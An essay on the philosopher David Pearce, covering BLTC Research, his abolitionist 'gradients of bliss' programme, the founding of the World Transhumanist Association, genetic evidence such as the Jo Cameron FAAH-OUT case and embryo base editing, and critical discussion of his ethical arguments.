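# David Pearce, BLTC Research and The Hedonistic Imperative

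## David Pearce, BLTC Research and the founding of the World Transhumanist Association

David Pearce (born April 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering, an undertaking he calls the abolitionist project. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in 1995, he predicts that our descendants will rewrite the genomes of humans and other animals to end suffering in all sentient creatures, meaning those that can have experiences, particularly pleasant or unpleasant ones. He argues that they should do so, and that "gradients of bliss", feelings that rise and fall with events but always stay above neutral, can serve the functions that pain serves now.

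Pearce grew up in Surrey. His parents, his grandparents and three of his great-grandparents were vegetarians, and his father was a Quaker. He won a scholarship to study politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford but never finished the degree. He was troubled by ageing before he was troubled by suffering. In an interview with Maitreya One (2017), in *Transhumanism 2017*, he recalled that as a small child he wanted to cure ageing. He also recalled deciding in his early teens, after reading Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

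### Transhumanism and the vocabulary of mood

Pearce considers himself a transhumanist, though he needed some persuading from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who later ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), posted to a mailing list, briefly defines transhumanism as the view that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of their biology and so "transform the human condition". Most transhumanists wanted longer lives and sharper minds, while Pearce is interested in mood and has a small set of terms for describing it.

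Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. In his replies to television viewers, collected in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce sketches today's human range as a scale from −10 to +10. Hedonic zero is the neutral midpoint. A person's hedonic set-point is the level around which their mood tends to settle. Genes partly determine it, and Pearce compares it to a thermostat that can be set high or low. The hedonic treadmill is the tendency of mood to drift back to the set-point after good or bad events. A pay rise, for example, cheers someone up only for a while. In an interview with Vallinder (2011) for a Swedish transhumanist magazine, Pearce described the treadmill as a "viciously effective set of negative feedback mechanisms" in the nervous system.

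Much of his programme follows from the last two terms. If mood always drifts back to a set-point, then only changing the set-point, not improving circumstances, can make people lastingly happier. In *The End of Suffering*, a magazine profile in Philosophy Now, he said that people with our present genome would still suffer in a Garden of Eden. As one piece of evidence, he told Vallinder that after thousands of years of material progress, people show little sign of being more contented than hunter-gatherers were. This evidence is weak because nobody measured the mood of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and genetics provides better evidence.

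### BLTC Research

Pearce set up BLTC Research in the same year as the manifesto. According to its *Mission Statement*, it aims to "abolish the biological substrates of suffering" in all sentient life. It pursues this aim by publishing rather than running experiments. Pearce told the website Nanoaging that he had run BLTC for a decade as "a vehicle to promote an abolitionist agenda".

Pearce campaigns because he thinks that the main obstacles are ideological and that changing minds is therefore the most needed work. I would not rely heavily on that premise, and Pearce himself gives reasons to doubt it.

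In a post on the genetics of mood, Pearce (2026) lists several "huge challenges": many genes each contribute a little to a trait, a single gene can have several effects, and development and surroundings change what a gene does. He adds that the technical obstacles look far less daunting than they did thirty years ago.

BLTC got its own internet domain on 29 August 1996, during a dispute over blood sports that Pearce recorded in HedWeb's *Dave's Diary* (1996), the journal on his personal site. Solicitors for the British Field Sports Society, a pro-hunting lobby, had threatened to sue his internet provider unless it removed a critique of blood sports from his pages by four o'clock on 28 August. They objected to the page's hidden keywords, which they thought had misled search engines; one engine now listed the critique above the society's own material. The provider kept the page up, and the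 deadline passed without incident. Pearce registered the domain the next day because the owner of a domain can move it to another host.

BLTC began as a joking abbreviation of "Better Living Through Chemistry", after an old motto of the chemical company DuPont. According to BLTC Research's *Paradise-Engineering FAQ*, the group dropped the long form because it understated the moral urgency of the project. BLTC has no formal membership and one tenet, that biotechnology should abolish suffering throughout the living world. It does not ask the public for money, but it invites billionaire philanthropists to get in touch in confidence. It mentions sympathisers in most countries but names no staff, and enquiries go to a mailbox under Pearce's first name. The Lifeboat Foundation's adviser profile, *David Pearce*, lists him as director of BLTC and, since 1997, of a web-hosting company, Knightsbridge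 Online. The hosting business may pay for the websites, but no public record of BLTC's income has been found.

By 2026 Pearce was listing 167 BLTC websites. The book catalogue has 2,001 titles "old, new, and forthcoming", but the count overstates how much has been written. The page for *How Biotechnology Will Abolish Suffering Forever*, for example, has only a title, a cover and a link to the next page. Pearce summarised 2024 as "One book and 2001 covers", and a year later he joked that the ratio of books to covers was slipping, with 500 more titles on the way. For now, the covers serve as slogans for the project. A Russian supporter has since generated a whole book from a single prompt to an AI tool. Pearce called it "AI slopaganda" and expects the quality to surpass that of human advocates soon.

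The one book mentioned in that remark is probably *Questions and Answers*, which Pearce dates to 2024 and which collects his answers on Quora. *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), edited by Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering, is a better introduction to his thought. It collects Pearce's essays on the abolitionist project, negative utilitarianism (the view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness), duties to animals, consciousness and the future of intelligent life.

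### Writing about drugs

Drugs take up more of the BLTC library than their role in Pearce's plan would suggest. In Lomeña's *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (2007), for the magazine Cronopis, Pearce called psychotherapeutic drugs "only stopgaps" until genetic medicine improves on them. He writes about them because, he said, most people want to know how to improve their own lives now and have little interest in how happy their descendants may be.

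His diary entry for 20 August 1996 shows how he judges a medicine. Nerve cells release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, and then pump it back in. A dopamine reuptake blocker slows the pump, so more dopamine stays active between cells. Pearce called it a disgrace that British doctors had no antidepressant that worked this way. He considered one such drug, bupropion, very safe at low doses, and noted that it occasionally causes seizures above 400 milligrams a day. Another, nomifensine, blocks the pump far more strongly, but its manufacturer had withdrawn it after finding that it caused a serious blood disorder in rare cases. Pearce argued that badly treated depression carries far higher risks.

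Pearce is right that a regulator or manufacturer who looks only at a drug's side effects leaves out the harm of the illness. But most patients who lose nomifensine can try another antidepressant, so the harm of taking it off the market falls on those who respond to nothing else. That harm has to be weighed against the risk of the blood disorder, and Pearce estimates neither the number of these patients nor the rate of the disorder. The entry makes a reasonable case for reopening the question but doesn't answer it.

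Pearce has written a monograph on MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, titled *MDMA: Utopian Pharmacology*. He still cites the drug when critics say that permanently happy people would stop caring about others. In 2025 he asked them to imagine safe, long-acting analogues of MDMA, "or better, their genetic equivalent". People on MDMA often feel elated and affectionate at once, so the example shows that high mood and concern for others can occur together, at least for a few hours. By specifying a safe, lasting version, Pearce grants that the existing drug gives only a glimpse of the state he wants and can't safely sustain it.

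Pearce told Vallinder that even the best drugs only relieve symptoms, that people may abuse them, and that nobody wants to medicate children from birth.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Pearce and Bostrom met after Bostrom, then a graduate student at the London School of Economics, read the manifesto and emailed some objections. Bostrom told Lomeña that Pearce had taken him for "some big shot professor" and was probably disappointed, though Pearce later described his visitor in his online diary as a "truth-hound in search of epistemic truffles". Pearce nagged Bostrom into getting a website. Bostrom proposed an umbrella organisation for transhumanists, but first had to overcome Pearce's doubt that ending suffering was central to what transhumanists wanted.

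Transhumanists already had an organisation, the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow had founded in 1992 after launching *Extropy* magazine in 1988. Many people first met transhumanist ideas on its mailing list in the mid-1990s. More's version of the philosophy, extropianism, had a clear libertarian flavour, with "spontaneous order" among its principles. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) writes that he and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 to create a general organisation for transhumanists across the political spectrum and to make the movement more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings.

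Bostrom (1998) emphasized the second aim when he announced the association by email on 2 February, in *Announcement*. His mission statement begins with "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He promised a journal and conferences, made membership free, and asked for volunteers to work on the web pages and design a logo. Below his university address, he listed the address of his own web page, which was on Pearce's site.

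The WTA had two founding documents. Bostrom produced the *Transhumanist FAQ*, with comments from more than fifty people and major contributions from several, including Pearce and More. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), a short statement of principles, has twenty-two authors. They include Pearce, Bostrom and the founders of the Extropians, More and Morrow, so the WTA was not a breakaway from that group.

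Pearce considers clause 7 the important part of the Declaration. In the wording the board adopted in March 2009, the signatories "advocate the well-being of all sentience", including humans, non-human animals, future artificial intellects and modified life forms. The commitment is older than that wording, since Pearce was already citing it in the 2007 interview. He reads it as a commitment to the abolitionist project, extended to the whole living world.

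The text need not be read that way. A person can advocate the well-being of animals and still think that some suffering is worth keeping, or that rewriting wild species would be a disaster. The Declaration also refers to overcoming "involuntary suffering" and relieving "grave suffering", which are narrower goals than abolishing all suffering. Pearce does not object to the limit to "involuntary" suffering, but in 2026 he compared optional suffering to "optional migraines" and predicted that the choice would come to seem fanciful. The Declaration lists twenty-two authors without showing who proposed clause 7. Pearce's influence is plausible, since the clause fits his concerns better than anyone else's.

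Bostrom's support for abolition was polite and guarded. In 2007 he agreed that people should take the abolitionist perspective into account, but he also cited "gargantuan technological obstacles" and said the resulting world was almost unimaginable. He and Pearce also disagreed about whether a computer could be conscious.

The WTA was loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit and grew to about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by the time Bostrom wrote his history. Neither founder did most of the organising. Pearce credited Hughes with the growth and admitted that he himself tended to hide behind his computer. The WTA took the name Humanity+ in 2008, and by 2011 Max More and his fellow Extropian Natasha Vita-More sat on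 its board. In an interview with Sussan (2025), in *Transhumanism 2025*, Pearce said that the ideas had gained influence since the 2000s but the movement had splintered, and that he missed the shared sense of "us".

### The three supers

Pearce sums up the transhumanist programme in three words: superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness. Superintelligence means minds far more capable than ours, superlongevity means lives that ageing no longer cuts short, and superhappiness means everyday well-being beyond the best people feel now. In 2007 he asked why parents should leave these things to the "cruel genetic roulette of natural selection" once technology allows a choice.

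The third word is his distinctive contribution. He told Vallinder that longer lives and greater intelligence will not leave people significantly happier unless someone also raises the set-point, because neither stops the hedonic treadmill. He therefore describes built-in well-being as the backdrop to other transhumanist ambitions, not a rival to them.

The argument depends on the hedonic treadmill, and requires mood to recover almost completely from almost everything. If some misfortunes lower a person's mood permanently, as the long illnesses of old age plausibly do, then preventing them would raise lifetime happiness without changing the set-point. If the treadmill works only part of the time, there would still be a strong case for changing the set-point, but other changes would matter too.

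Pearce has been more cautious about timing than many transhumanists. In 2007 he feared that ending ageing might take centuries. By 2026, after an AI boom that he admits surprised him, he was asking whether AI could help end suffering this century, and he worried more about politics than about the technology.

### Influence and reach

Pearce co-founded transhumanism's main association and helped to write both founding documents. Bostrom's 1998 essay *What is Transhumanism?* drew on him in a passage about drugs that might give "constant, indefinitely sustainable mood-elevation without being addictive". Bostrom's 2005 history of the movement treated Pearce's transhumanism as a distinctive strand. In 2002 Pearce also founded an Abolitionist Society with Pablo Stafforini, Sean Henderson and Jaime Savage.

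Pearce has a looser connection to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Pearce (2015) spoke at its EA Global conference in Melbourne, and members have given him an entry on their main discussion site, the EA Forum. People in the movement know his proposal well enough to argue about it, and at least one who shares his concern about suffering, Brian Tomasik, has put his effort elsewhere. The further reading in EA Forum's *David Pearce* includes Tomasik's essay *Why I don't focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*.

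Pearce also sits on several advisory boards, according to the EA Forum. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, chiefly from advanced AI. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering campaigns for the relief of extreme pain, and the Qualia Research Institute studies consciousness. All three share his concern with suffering or the nature of experience. A seat on an advisory board suggests that a group respects him, but it does not show that he shaped its work. The first two groups have programmes quite unlike his plan to redesign the genome.

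Opinion on wild animal suffering has clearly moved closer to Pearce's view, whether or not he deserves the credit. In March 2025 he spoke in Berkeley at AI for Animals, a conference where participants discussed it as a serious problem, and he remarked that only ten years earlier the subject had been "Crank Alley". He spoke again in London in May.

Pearce has answered questions from the general public on Quora since 2015. He probably reached his largest recent audience on 24 August 2025, when the German public broadcaster ZDF showed a late-night conversation between him and the philosopher Richard David Precht on life without suffering. Precht raised an objection Pearce had not heard before, that lions and other predators re-engineered to eat plants might lose interest in sex, like the giant panda. Some viewers were harsher in comments that Pearce translated and reposted. One compared transhumanists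 to the racial theorists of the Third Reich, and another imagined a population sedated with happy pills. Pearce replied to the more measured comments and concluded that Germany was not ready for genome reform.

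## Gradients of bliss: replacing pain, and the genetic evidence

Under Pearce's gradients of bliss, mood would still vary, but always above hedonic zero. The German viewer who imagined a population sedated with happy pills was picturing one constant mood instead. In 2026 Pearce compared these gradients to lovemaking, which has "peaks and dips" but is pleasurable throughout. He calls the design of such lives paradise engineering. He dwells on it partly because, in his experience, talking only about suffering depresses people and loses most of the audience.

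Pearce thinks uniform bliss, with no dips in mood, is possible but more radical, since machines would have to provide all the guidance that changes in mood provide now. Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. The familiar image of it comes from laboratory rats that press a lever for days to fire an electrode in their own heads, neglecting food and sleep. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) accepts wireheading as a legitimate choice for people who want it, but complains that it has come to represent his whole approach because it is the easiest option to picture. A numb person, by contrast, might live between −1 and +1 on Pearce's scale from −10 to +10, with little pain, little joy and little guidance about what to do next.

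### The argument from signalling

Pearce starts from the function of pain, which makes an animal pull away from damage, rest an injured limb and avoid the same mistake later. He argues that pain can do this only because it differs from how the animal feels otherwise. An animal that felt superb when safe and merely good when injured would have the same information as one that felt fine when safe and dreadful when injured. Hedonic set-points already differ between people, partly because of their genes, and parents and doctors will increasingly be able to choose or alter those genes. He concludes that humanity could keep the signal and lift the whole range of feeling above hedonic zero.

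BLTC's *Life in the Far North* opens with a passage from David Hume, who suggested in 1779 that hungry or tired animals "might feel a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain. It also quotes a warning from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who called emotion a compass and said that a compass "perpetually stuck on north is worthless". Pearce replies that many people already have a compass stuck on south. People with chronic depression still have better and worse days and act on the difference, and hyperthymic people, whose set-point is unusually high, still enjoy some days and activities more than others. Gilbert's objection therefore applies to uniform bliss but not to gradients of bliss.

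Pearce infers more from the genetic evidence than it supports. Twin studies usually attribute about a third to a half of the differences in well-being to genes. That figure describes variation among people today. It gives good reason to expect that genetic changes could move a child from the middle of the current range towards the top, but it is no evidence that any genome could keep a human brain permanently above that range. Pearce himself writes that even people who are happy from day to day go through wretched spells.

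### Moving the scale

Pearce often illustrates the change with numbers, replacing a range of −10 to +10 with one of +70 to +100. The new range is 30 points wide instead of 20, so it leaves room for finer distinctions. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 blog article about a company inspired by Pearce, has a simpler version in which a range of −50 to +50 becomes one of +50 to +150, with no change in width.

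If a pure slide adds 80 to every hour of a life, any hour that felt better than another still does. Hours at −1 and −5, for example, move to 79 and 75. The order of totals can change, however, because longer experiences gain more. If an experience lasts *T* hours and its feelings add up to *H*, the slide raises the total to *H* + 80*T*.

| Option | Total today | Total with 80 added per hour |
|---|---|---|
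| One hour at −1 | −1 | 79 |
| Two hours at −1 | −2 | 158 |
| One hour at −1, then one at 0 | −1 | 159 |

Today one hour of mild toothache is better than two. After the slide, someone who chose by totals would pick two hours, which total 158, over one hour, which totals 79. If the shorter toothache is followed by a neutral hour, as in the last row, that option has the higher total. The preference reverses only when one option contains more hours of experience than the other.

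Most daily choices would stay the same because they divide up a fixed stretch of waking life, but choices about how long to live would change. A dying patient may now have good reason to refuse another month at −1, but at +79 the same month would be well worth having. The patient would be right to want it if it really felt that good. Even so, Pearce's promise that people can keep as many of their existing preferences as they please isn't quite true here.

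### Urgency without unpleasantness

Pain carries information, and it also drives the sufferer to act immediately. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a drop from +95 to +70 would prompt action as strongly. Bostrom told Philosophy Now that people who no longer felt pain on a hot stove would need some other system to make them pull their hand away quickly.

People born unable to feel pain show what happens when nothing replaces it. The gene SCN9A codes for a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, and traced the condition to broken copies of this gene. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The boy who first drew the team's attention, a street performer who put knives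 through his arms, died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

These injuries are a decisive argument against numbness but a weaker one against gradients, because the children had no pleasant signal in place of the painful one. Paul Brand, a surgeon whose leprosy patients kept damaging hands they could not feel, came closer to testing a replacement for pain. He gave them gloves with pressure sensors that set off a warning sound or light. Patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish a job, and when Brand used electric shocks instead, they switched the device off.

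People can easily override a neutral warning. But the wearer loses no pleasure by ignoring a bleep, whereas an injured person in Pearce's scheme would feel a sharp drop in pleasure, and people do hurry to protect their pleasures. Nobody has tested whether they would act quickly enough. Pearce allows for smart prostheses that would take over the protective reflexes, which suggests that he isn't certain either.

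### Jo Cameron

When Pearce proposed his biological programme in 1995, he had no living example of it. He wanted to multiply the cells of the mesolimbic dopamine system, a reward circuit that by his count has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons, and to weaken the feedback that restrains them. He hoped this would bring a "modest initial hundredfold" gain in the capacity for well-being. Serotonin would add calm and affection, and people would take slow-acting drugs until germline editing, which alters an embryo and all its descendants, made happiness inborn. Later, people would rewire the links between reward circuits and the cortex to choose what to be happy about.

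Pearce admitted that some of the neuroscience was "simplistic to the point of parody". His reliance on dopamine has held up worst. Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists have since gathered strong evidence that dopamine drives wanting more than enjoyment, so a hugely enlarged dopamine system might leave people craving rather than content. The lever-pressing rats may also have been feeling craving rather than pleasure.

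Pearce's supporters now begin their case with a Scottish woman, since identified as Jo Cameron, whom Habib, Okorokov and colleagues described in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). After an operation on her arthritic thumb at 66, she rated her pain at zero out of ten and took nothing stronger than paracetamol. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

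The team read DNA from Cameron, her mother and her two children, and compared her blood with that of four unrelated people. They found two genetic differences in Cameron that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like molecule the body makes. She carries a common variant that weakens the enzyme, and she lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her anandamide level was 70 per cent above the average of the four controls, and her levels of two related molecules were roughly triple.

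Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, then cut the same stretch out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, which reduced FAAH's output by about half. FAAH-OUT normally helps keep the neighbouring FAAH gene switched on by preventing chemical tags from silencing it. The deleted stretch also contains a short sequence that boosts FAAH directly.

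The experiment is good evidence that the deletion weakens FAAH, but it is much less clear whether weak FAAH explains Cameron's temperament. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and reports only partial insensitivity to pain. The variant alone does little. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, a review, describes a study of about 900 women who had surgery for breast cancer, in which the 72 with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain. An amateur analyst cited by Astral Codex Ten found several people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, who had both of Cameron's mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. A database could easily miss such people, since doctors missed Cameron for 65 years. But the doubt is serious, because most past claims that a single gene explains a striking trait have failed.

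Cameron is nevertheless the best human evidence Pearce has. She taught children with special needs, married twice, has strong political opinions and cries at sad films. Her life contradicts the idea that people need anxiety and misery to function, but it doesn't show that pain's warning function survives intact. Habib and colleagues report that she often noticed burns only after smelling her burning flesh, and that her hip joint degenerated severely without hurting. She also has long-standing memory lapses.

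### Copying her in adults

Drug companies were trying to block FAAH before Cameron's case became known. Mikaeili and colleagues report that after twenty years of work, none of these drugs had reached clinical use. Pfizer's drug did not relieve knee arthritis pain in a placebo-controlled trial. In 2016 another company's drug killed one trial participant and put five in hospital, though researchers later attributed the harm to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

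The Pfizer result is more damaging for Pearce's supporters. According to *An Update* (The Far Out Initiative, 2026), the drug raised anandamide about tenfold, far more than the 70 per cent elevation measured in Cameron's blood. If anandamide in the blood explained her painlessness, the patients who took the drug should have felt much better.

In 2023, Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative, the company that Astral Codex Ten profiled. He did so in conversation with Pearce, who became its director of bioethics. The company planned to reproduce Cameron's condition in adults with minicircles, small rings of DNA that work for a few months and then break down. It also planned to breed livestock with similar mutations. It abandoned the programme in 2026, citing the failed trial, the doubtful replication and the difficulty of getting minicircles to work. It added that Cameron's brain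 had developed under altered chemistry from the womb onwards, and that no treatment at 35 can recreate this.

The company now wants to aim focused ultrasound at particular brain circuits to reduce chronic distress while preserving normal responses to real threats. Even Pearce's closest institutional ally, then, no longer proposes to eliminate those responses. In May 2026 it was seeking $100,000 to cover about a year, and its account on the funding site Manifund shows a balance of $20.

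### Choosing and editing embryos

If Cameron's condition has to begin in the womb, the remaining route is through embryos. Couples who use IVF can already test embryos and pick one, but they can only choose among variants that the parents carry. If a genetic score predicts 5 per cent of the differences in well-being between people, and a couple has five embryos, the expected gain from choosing the best is √0.05 × √½ × 1.16, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The √½ is included because siblings vary less than strangers, and 1.16 is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of five exceeds the mean. A child who would have been average moves to about the 57th percentile. Ten embryos raise the gain only to 0.24. Selection could prevent some misery, but it would not bring anyone near +70.

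Editing can introduce variants that neither parent has. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and early embryos repair such cuts badly. Base editing instead nicks one strand and changes a single letter. The New York Times (2026) reported that doctors used it in 2025 to cure a baby with a potentially lethal disorder.

In June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported using base editing on human embryos in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. They targeted a cholesterol gene and two blood genes, chosen because researchers know them well. When they injected the editor as a protein, 47 of 77 cells from 13 embryos had the cholesterol edit on both copies of the gene, 18 had it on one and 12 on neither. The targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined.

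Large problems remain. Seven of nine embryos were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edit. A clinic that tests only a few cells can't be sure which edits the brain will carry. Unintended edits elsewhere in the genome also varied with the guide molecule (Palmgren 2026, *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*). When the study appeared in *Nature* in September, its first author told IOCB Prague, one of the institutes involved, that researchers must answer many safety questions before any clinical use. Pearce wrote that he looks forward to "a base-edited biosphere".

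Pearce's own list of targets, also from 2026, consists of SCN9A, FAAH, FAAH-OUT, SLC6A4, BDNF, FKBP5, OPRM1, COMT, CRHR1, HTR2A, OXTR and the pair IL6 and TNF. He concedes that there are genetic complications, but suggests that changing these targets could "defang and even trivialise unpleasant experience".

Earlier depression research often focused on SLC6A4, BDNF, COMT and HTR2A, but very large studies have since found them no more closely linked to depression than other genes. Loss of SCN9A left children biting through their tongues, so any edit to that gene would have to reduce pain without eliminating it. If each of twelve edits reached both copies of its gene as often as the cholesterol edit did, and independently of the others, fewer than three cells in a thousand would carry all twelve. Better editing tools will raise that proportion, but researchers would still have to determine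 which edits to make.

### A thousand years or one century

*The Hedonistic Imperative* predicted that suffering would be abolished over "the next thousand years or so" and that the world's last unpleasant experience would be a precisely dateable event. Pearce now remembers the forecast as hundreds of years, and he asks whether AI could do the work this century. He believes an equivalent of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could design combinations of gene variants for lifelong gradients of bliss. Yet the manifesto's abstract, which used to call the project "hugely ambitious but technically feasible", now calls it "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

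AlphaFold's makers could train it on a huge public archive of proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured, but no one has an archive of genomes matched with reliable records of how people felt over a lifetime. Pearce wants to sequence extreme hyperthymics and their relatives, which would be a sensible way to start one. AI may well shorten the search for candidate genes, perhaps by decades, but no one will know that a genome gives lifelong happiness until somebody has lived with it for a long time. Although a first generation of people with much higher set-points seems possible this century, ending all suffering by 2100 does not seem possible, even without political delays.

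### Brave New World

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world state breeds people for their jobs, conditions them to like their lot and supplies a drug, soma, for any remaining gloom. Its citizens are content, shallow and easy to govern. Pearce argues that soma is a poor model for the happiness he proposes because it flattens people, and that Huxley's world has "no depth of feeling, no ferment of ideas". Stimulants can already lift mood while sharpening attention and drive. He adds that low-ranking rats on Prozac stop submitting to others, and that very happy people are hard to dominate.

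This answers the charge of shallowness well, and Cameron, who goes on protests, is slight evidence in its favour. It answers the charge of control less well. Discontent is one way people discover that they are being treated badly, so whoever sets their lowest mood also influences how much they will put up with. The manifesto adds to this worry because it envisages powers that would let a government control people without soma. Pearce expected that society would need "neuro-architectural planning permission" for its designer heavens, that people would be easier to harmonise once they were "all loved up", and that the law might one day forbid re-creating ordinary human consciousness.

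Gradients could in principle preserve political anger as a sharp fall in well-being that people act to reverse. That would depend on who designs the gradients, so a defensible version of the programme must leave the choices to parents and patients, not states. Pearce does now stress freedom of choice. The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton saw a danger even if individuals make the choices. He told Philosophy Now that a society which kept its citizens very driven, but less happy than they could be, would defeat one that made them as happy as possible. Pearce's evidence about confident rats concerns individuals, so it doesn't address competition between societies.

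### Authenticity, boredom and depth

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience, and argued that most people would refuse a life inside it because they want their happiness to be based on something real. Gradients of bliss avoid the simplest form of this objection, because a person with a high set-point would still respond to what happened to a friend, feeling better when the friend recovered than when the friend fell ill.

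They would lose sorrow. After her first husband killed himself, Cameron was back at work the day after the funeral. She told an interviewer that she wasn't being cold, and that when you can't help one person any more you have to help everyone else. If grief matters because it makes people remember the dead and care for the living, a dip from +95 to +70 might have the same effect. But no pleasant feeling can replace grief if it matters because some events deserve it. Many of Pearce's critics can't give up this second view, which he has to reject because he holds that only the quality of experience has value in itself. When a BBC poll asked people about a legal drug that would make them happy without side effects, 72 per cent said they would not take it.

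Boredom is an easier case. It is unpleasant but useful, because it drives people away from activities that have stopped rewarding them. A drop in enjoyment from +95 to +75 would do the same, provided people noticed and cared about it. Pearce also rejects the idea that people need bad times to appreciate good ones. He points out that some people are depressed all their lives and don't need happy periods to feel that way.

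The worry about lost depth is hardest to dismiss where it concerns understanding other people's suffering. Pearce writes that anyone who truly understood suicidal despair would go insane, and that even he doesn't really understand what he is writing about. Someone who had never fallen below +70 would understand despair even less. That ignorance would do no harm in a world without suffering, but people with high set-points would first live for generations alongside people without them. During that time, doctors and legislators who had never felt low might badly underestimate the suffering of those who had.

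## Why abolish suffering? Pearce on value, identity, birth and animals

In Chapter Two of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, on HedWeb, Pearce argues for carrying out his programme because it would give people what they already spend their lives seeking and because morality requires it. He says readers can safely skip the chapter, though it contains most of his argument that the programme is worth carrying out.

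### What people already want

The practical argument rests on psychological hedonism, the theory that people act to gain pleasure and avoid displeasure. Pearce treats it as a rule of thumb with exceptions. His main evidence comes from introspection. He has never caught himself choosing one option when the thought of another was clearly more satisfying. He admits that this evidence looks weak and supports it with the example of heroin, which can corrupt the most upright person because it acts on the same opioid system as food, sex and company. If everyone seeks the same brain states under different descriptions, and the hedonic treadmill prevents better circumstances from producing them lastingly, it is rational to produce them directly.

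But finding a thought satisfying is different from wanting satisfaction. A mother whose child has fallen into a river finds the thought of rescuing the child far more satisfying than the thought of standing by. Yet if she were offered a pill that would convince her for life that the child was safe, she would still jump in. Pearce can fit her into his theory, since he allows that people act on the imagined happiness of others and even die for it. But then the theory no longer implies that she would accept a brain state in place of what she wants. Addiction is also poor evidence about enjoyment if, as Berridge found, dopamine drives wanting more than liking. This leaves the modest argument that nearly everyone wants to be happier, among other things, and a higher set-point would help.

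### From my pain to everyone's

Pearce's moral argument depends on hedonic value realism, the claim that pain is bad and pleasure good in themselves, as a matter of fact. It has three steps:

1. When I am in pain, the pain shows itself to me as bad.
2. I have no special place in the world.
3. So pain is bad wherever it occurs.

He defends the first step by comparing value with the colour red. Light has no colour in itself, and redness as people experience it exists only in brains. But brains are part of the world, so it is an objective fact that the world contains experiences of red. Pearce thinks value exists in the same way, as a quality of some experiences.

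Pearce himself raises the awkward case of Hitler, who found persecuting Jews valuable, so the persecution apparently had some value. He answers that nobody perceives the outside world directly. Each brain runs a simulation, and the evil Hitler hated was a real feature of his simulation, which he mistook for a feature of the people outside it. His acts were wrong because of what they did to those people. Under this answer, the persecution itself doesn't count as good, but any pleasure Hitler took in it still counts for something. A classical utilitarian has to accept this and say the victims' suffering vastly outweighed his pleasure.

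The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names Pearce among his targets in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. He imagines a nihilist who thinks that nothing matters, yet agrees that pleasure feels good and that people know this as directly as they know anything. The nihilist still denies that anyone has a reason to promote pleasure, because "feels good" only describes an experience.

The same ambiguity affects the word "bad" in Pearce's argument. If it means "feels awful", the first step is certain, but the conclusion is only that everyone's pain feels awful to them. If it means "gives people a reason to stop it", introspection doesn't obviously establish the first step. Even if my agony gives me a reason to end it, the argument needs a further premise to explain why it gives you one too.

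Pearce replies that nobody can sensibly ask whether an experience found painful is really painful, and that the same holds for value. Carlsmith considers a similar argument by another hedonist, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who defines goodness as the way pleasure feels. He points out that introspection can't show this definition to be correct. In his example, a physicist named Phoebe has formally refused to enter an experience machine, but a neighbour drugs her and puts her in one, where she is happier. Many people think the neighbour wronged her, and a hedonist can't dismiss that judgement merely by saying how directly we know our own pleasures.

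Carlsmith's objection defeats Pearce's claim to have found value by introspection. But the second step still has some force against anyone who already accepts that their own agony gives them a reason to act. They have to explain why only their own agony does so, and "because it's mine" is a weak explanation.

### Whose pain is it?

The common-sense view, called closed individualism, is that one person lasts from birth to death. Under empty individualism, each person is a series of subjects that each exist for only a moment. Under open individualism, there is only one subject, who is everybody. The physicist Freeman Dyson came up with this last idea as a schoolboy in 1939 and thought it would end war.

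In *One for All and All for One* (2019), Pearce writes that empty individualism is true, although his ethical sympathies lie with open individualism. He argues that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other, and that people change too much to pass this test. Half of a typical brain protein, for example, is gone within about two weeks. This is a weak argument against common sense, because a kettle that is hot at noon and cold at six is still one kettle, and "hot at noon" is true of it at both times. A reader of the essay objected separately that open individualists count centres of awareness, not bodies, so facts about proteins don't affect their view.

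Open individualism would supply the missing premise. If it were true, the pig in the factory farm would be me, and, as Pearce notes, choosing a veggie burger would be self-interested. But he thinks the theory is false, so he can't rely on it.

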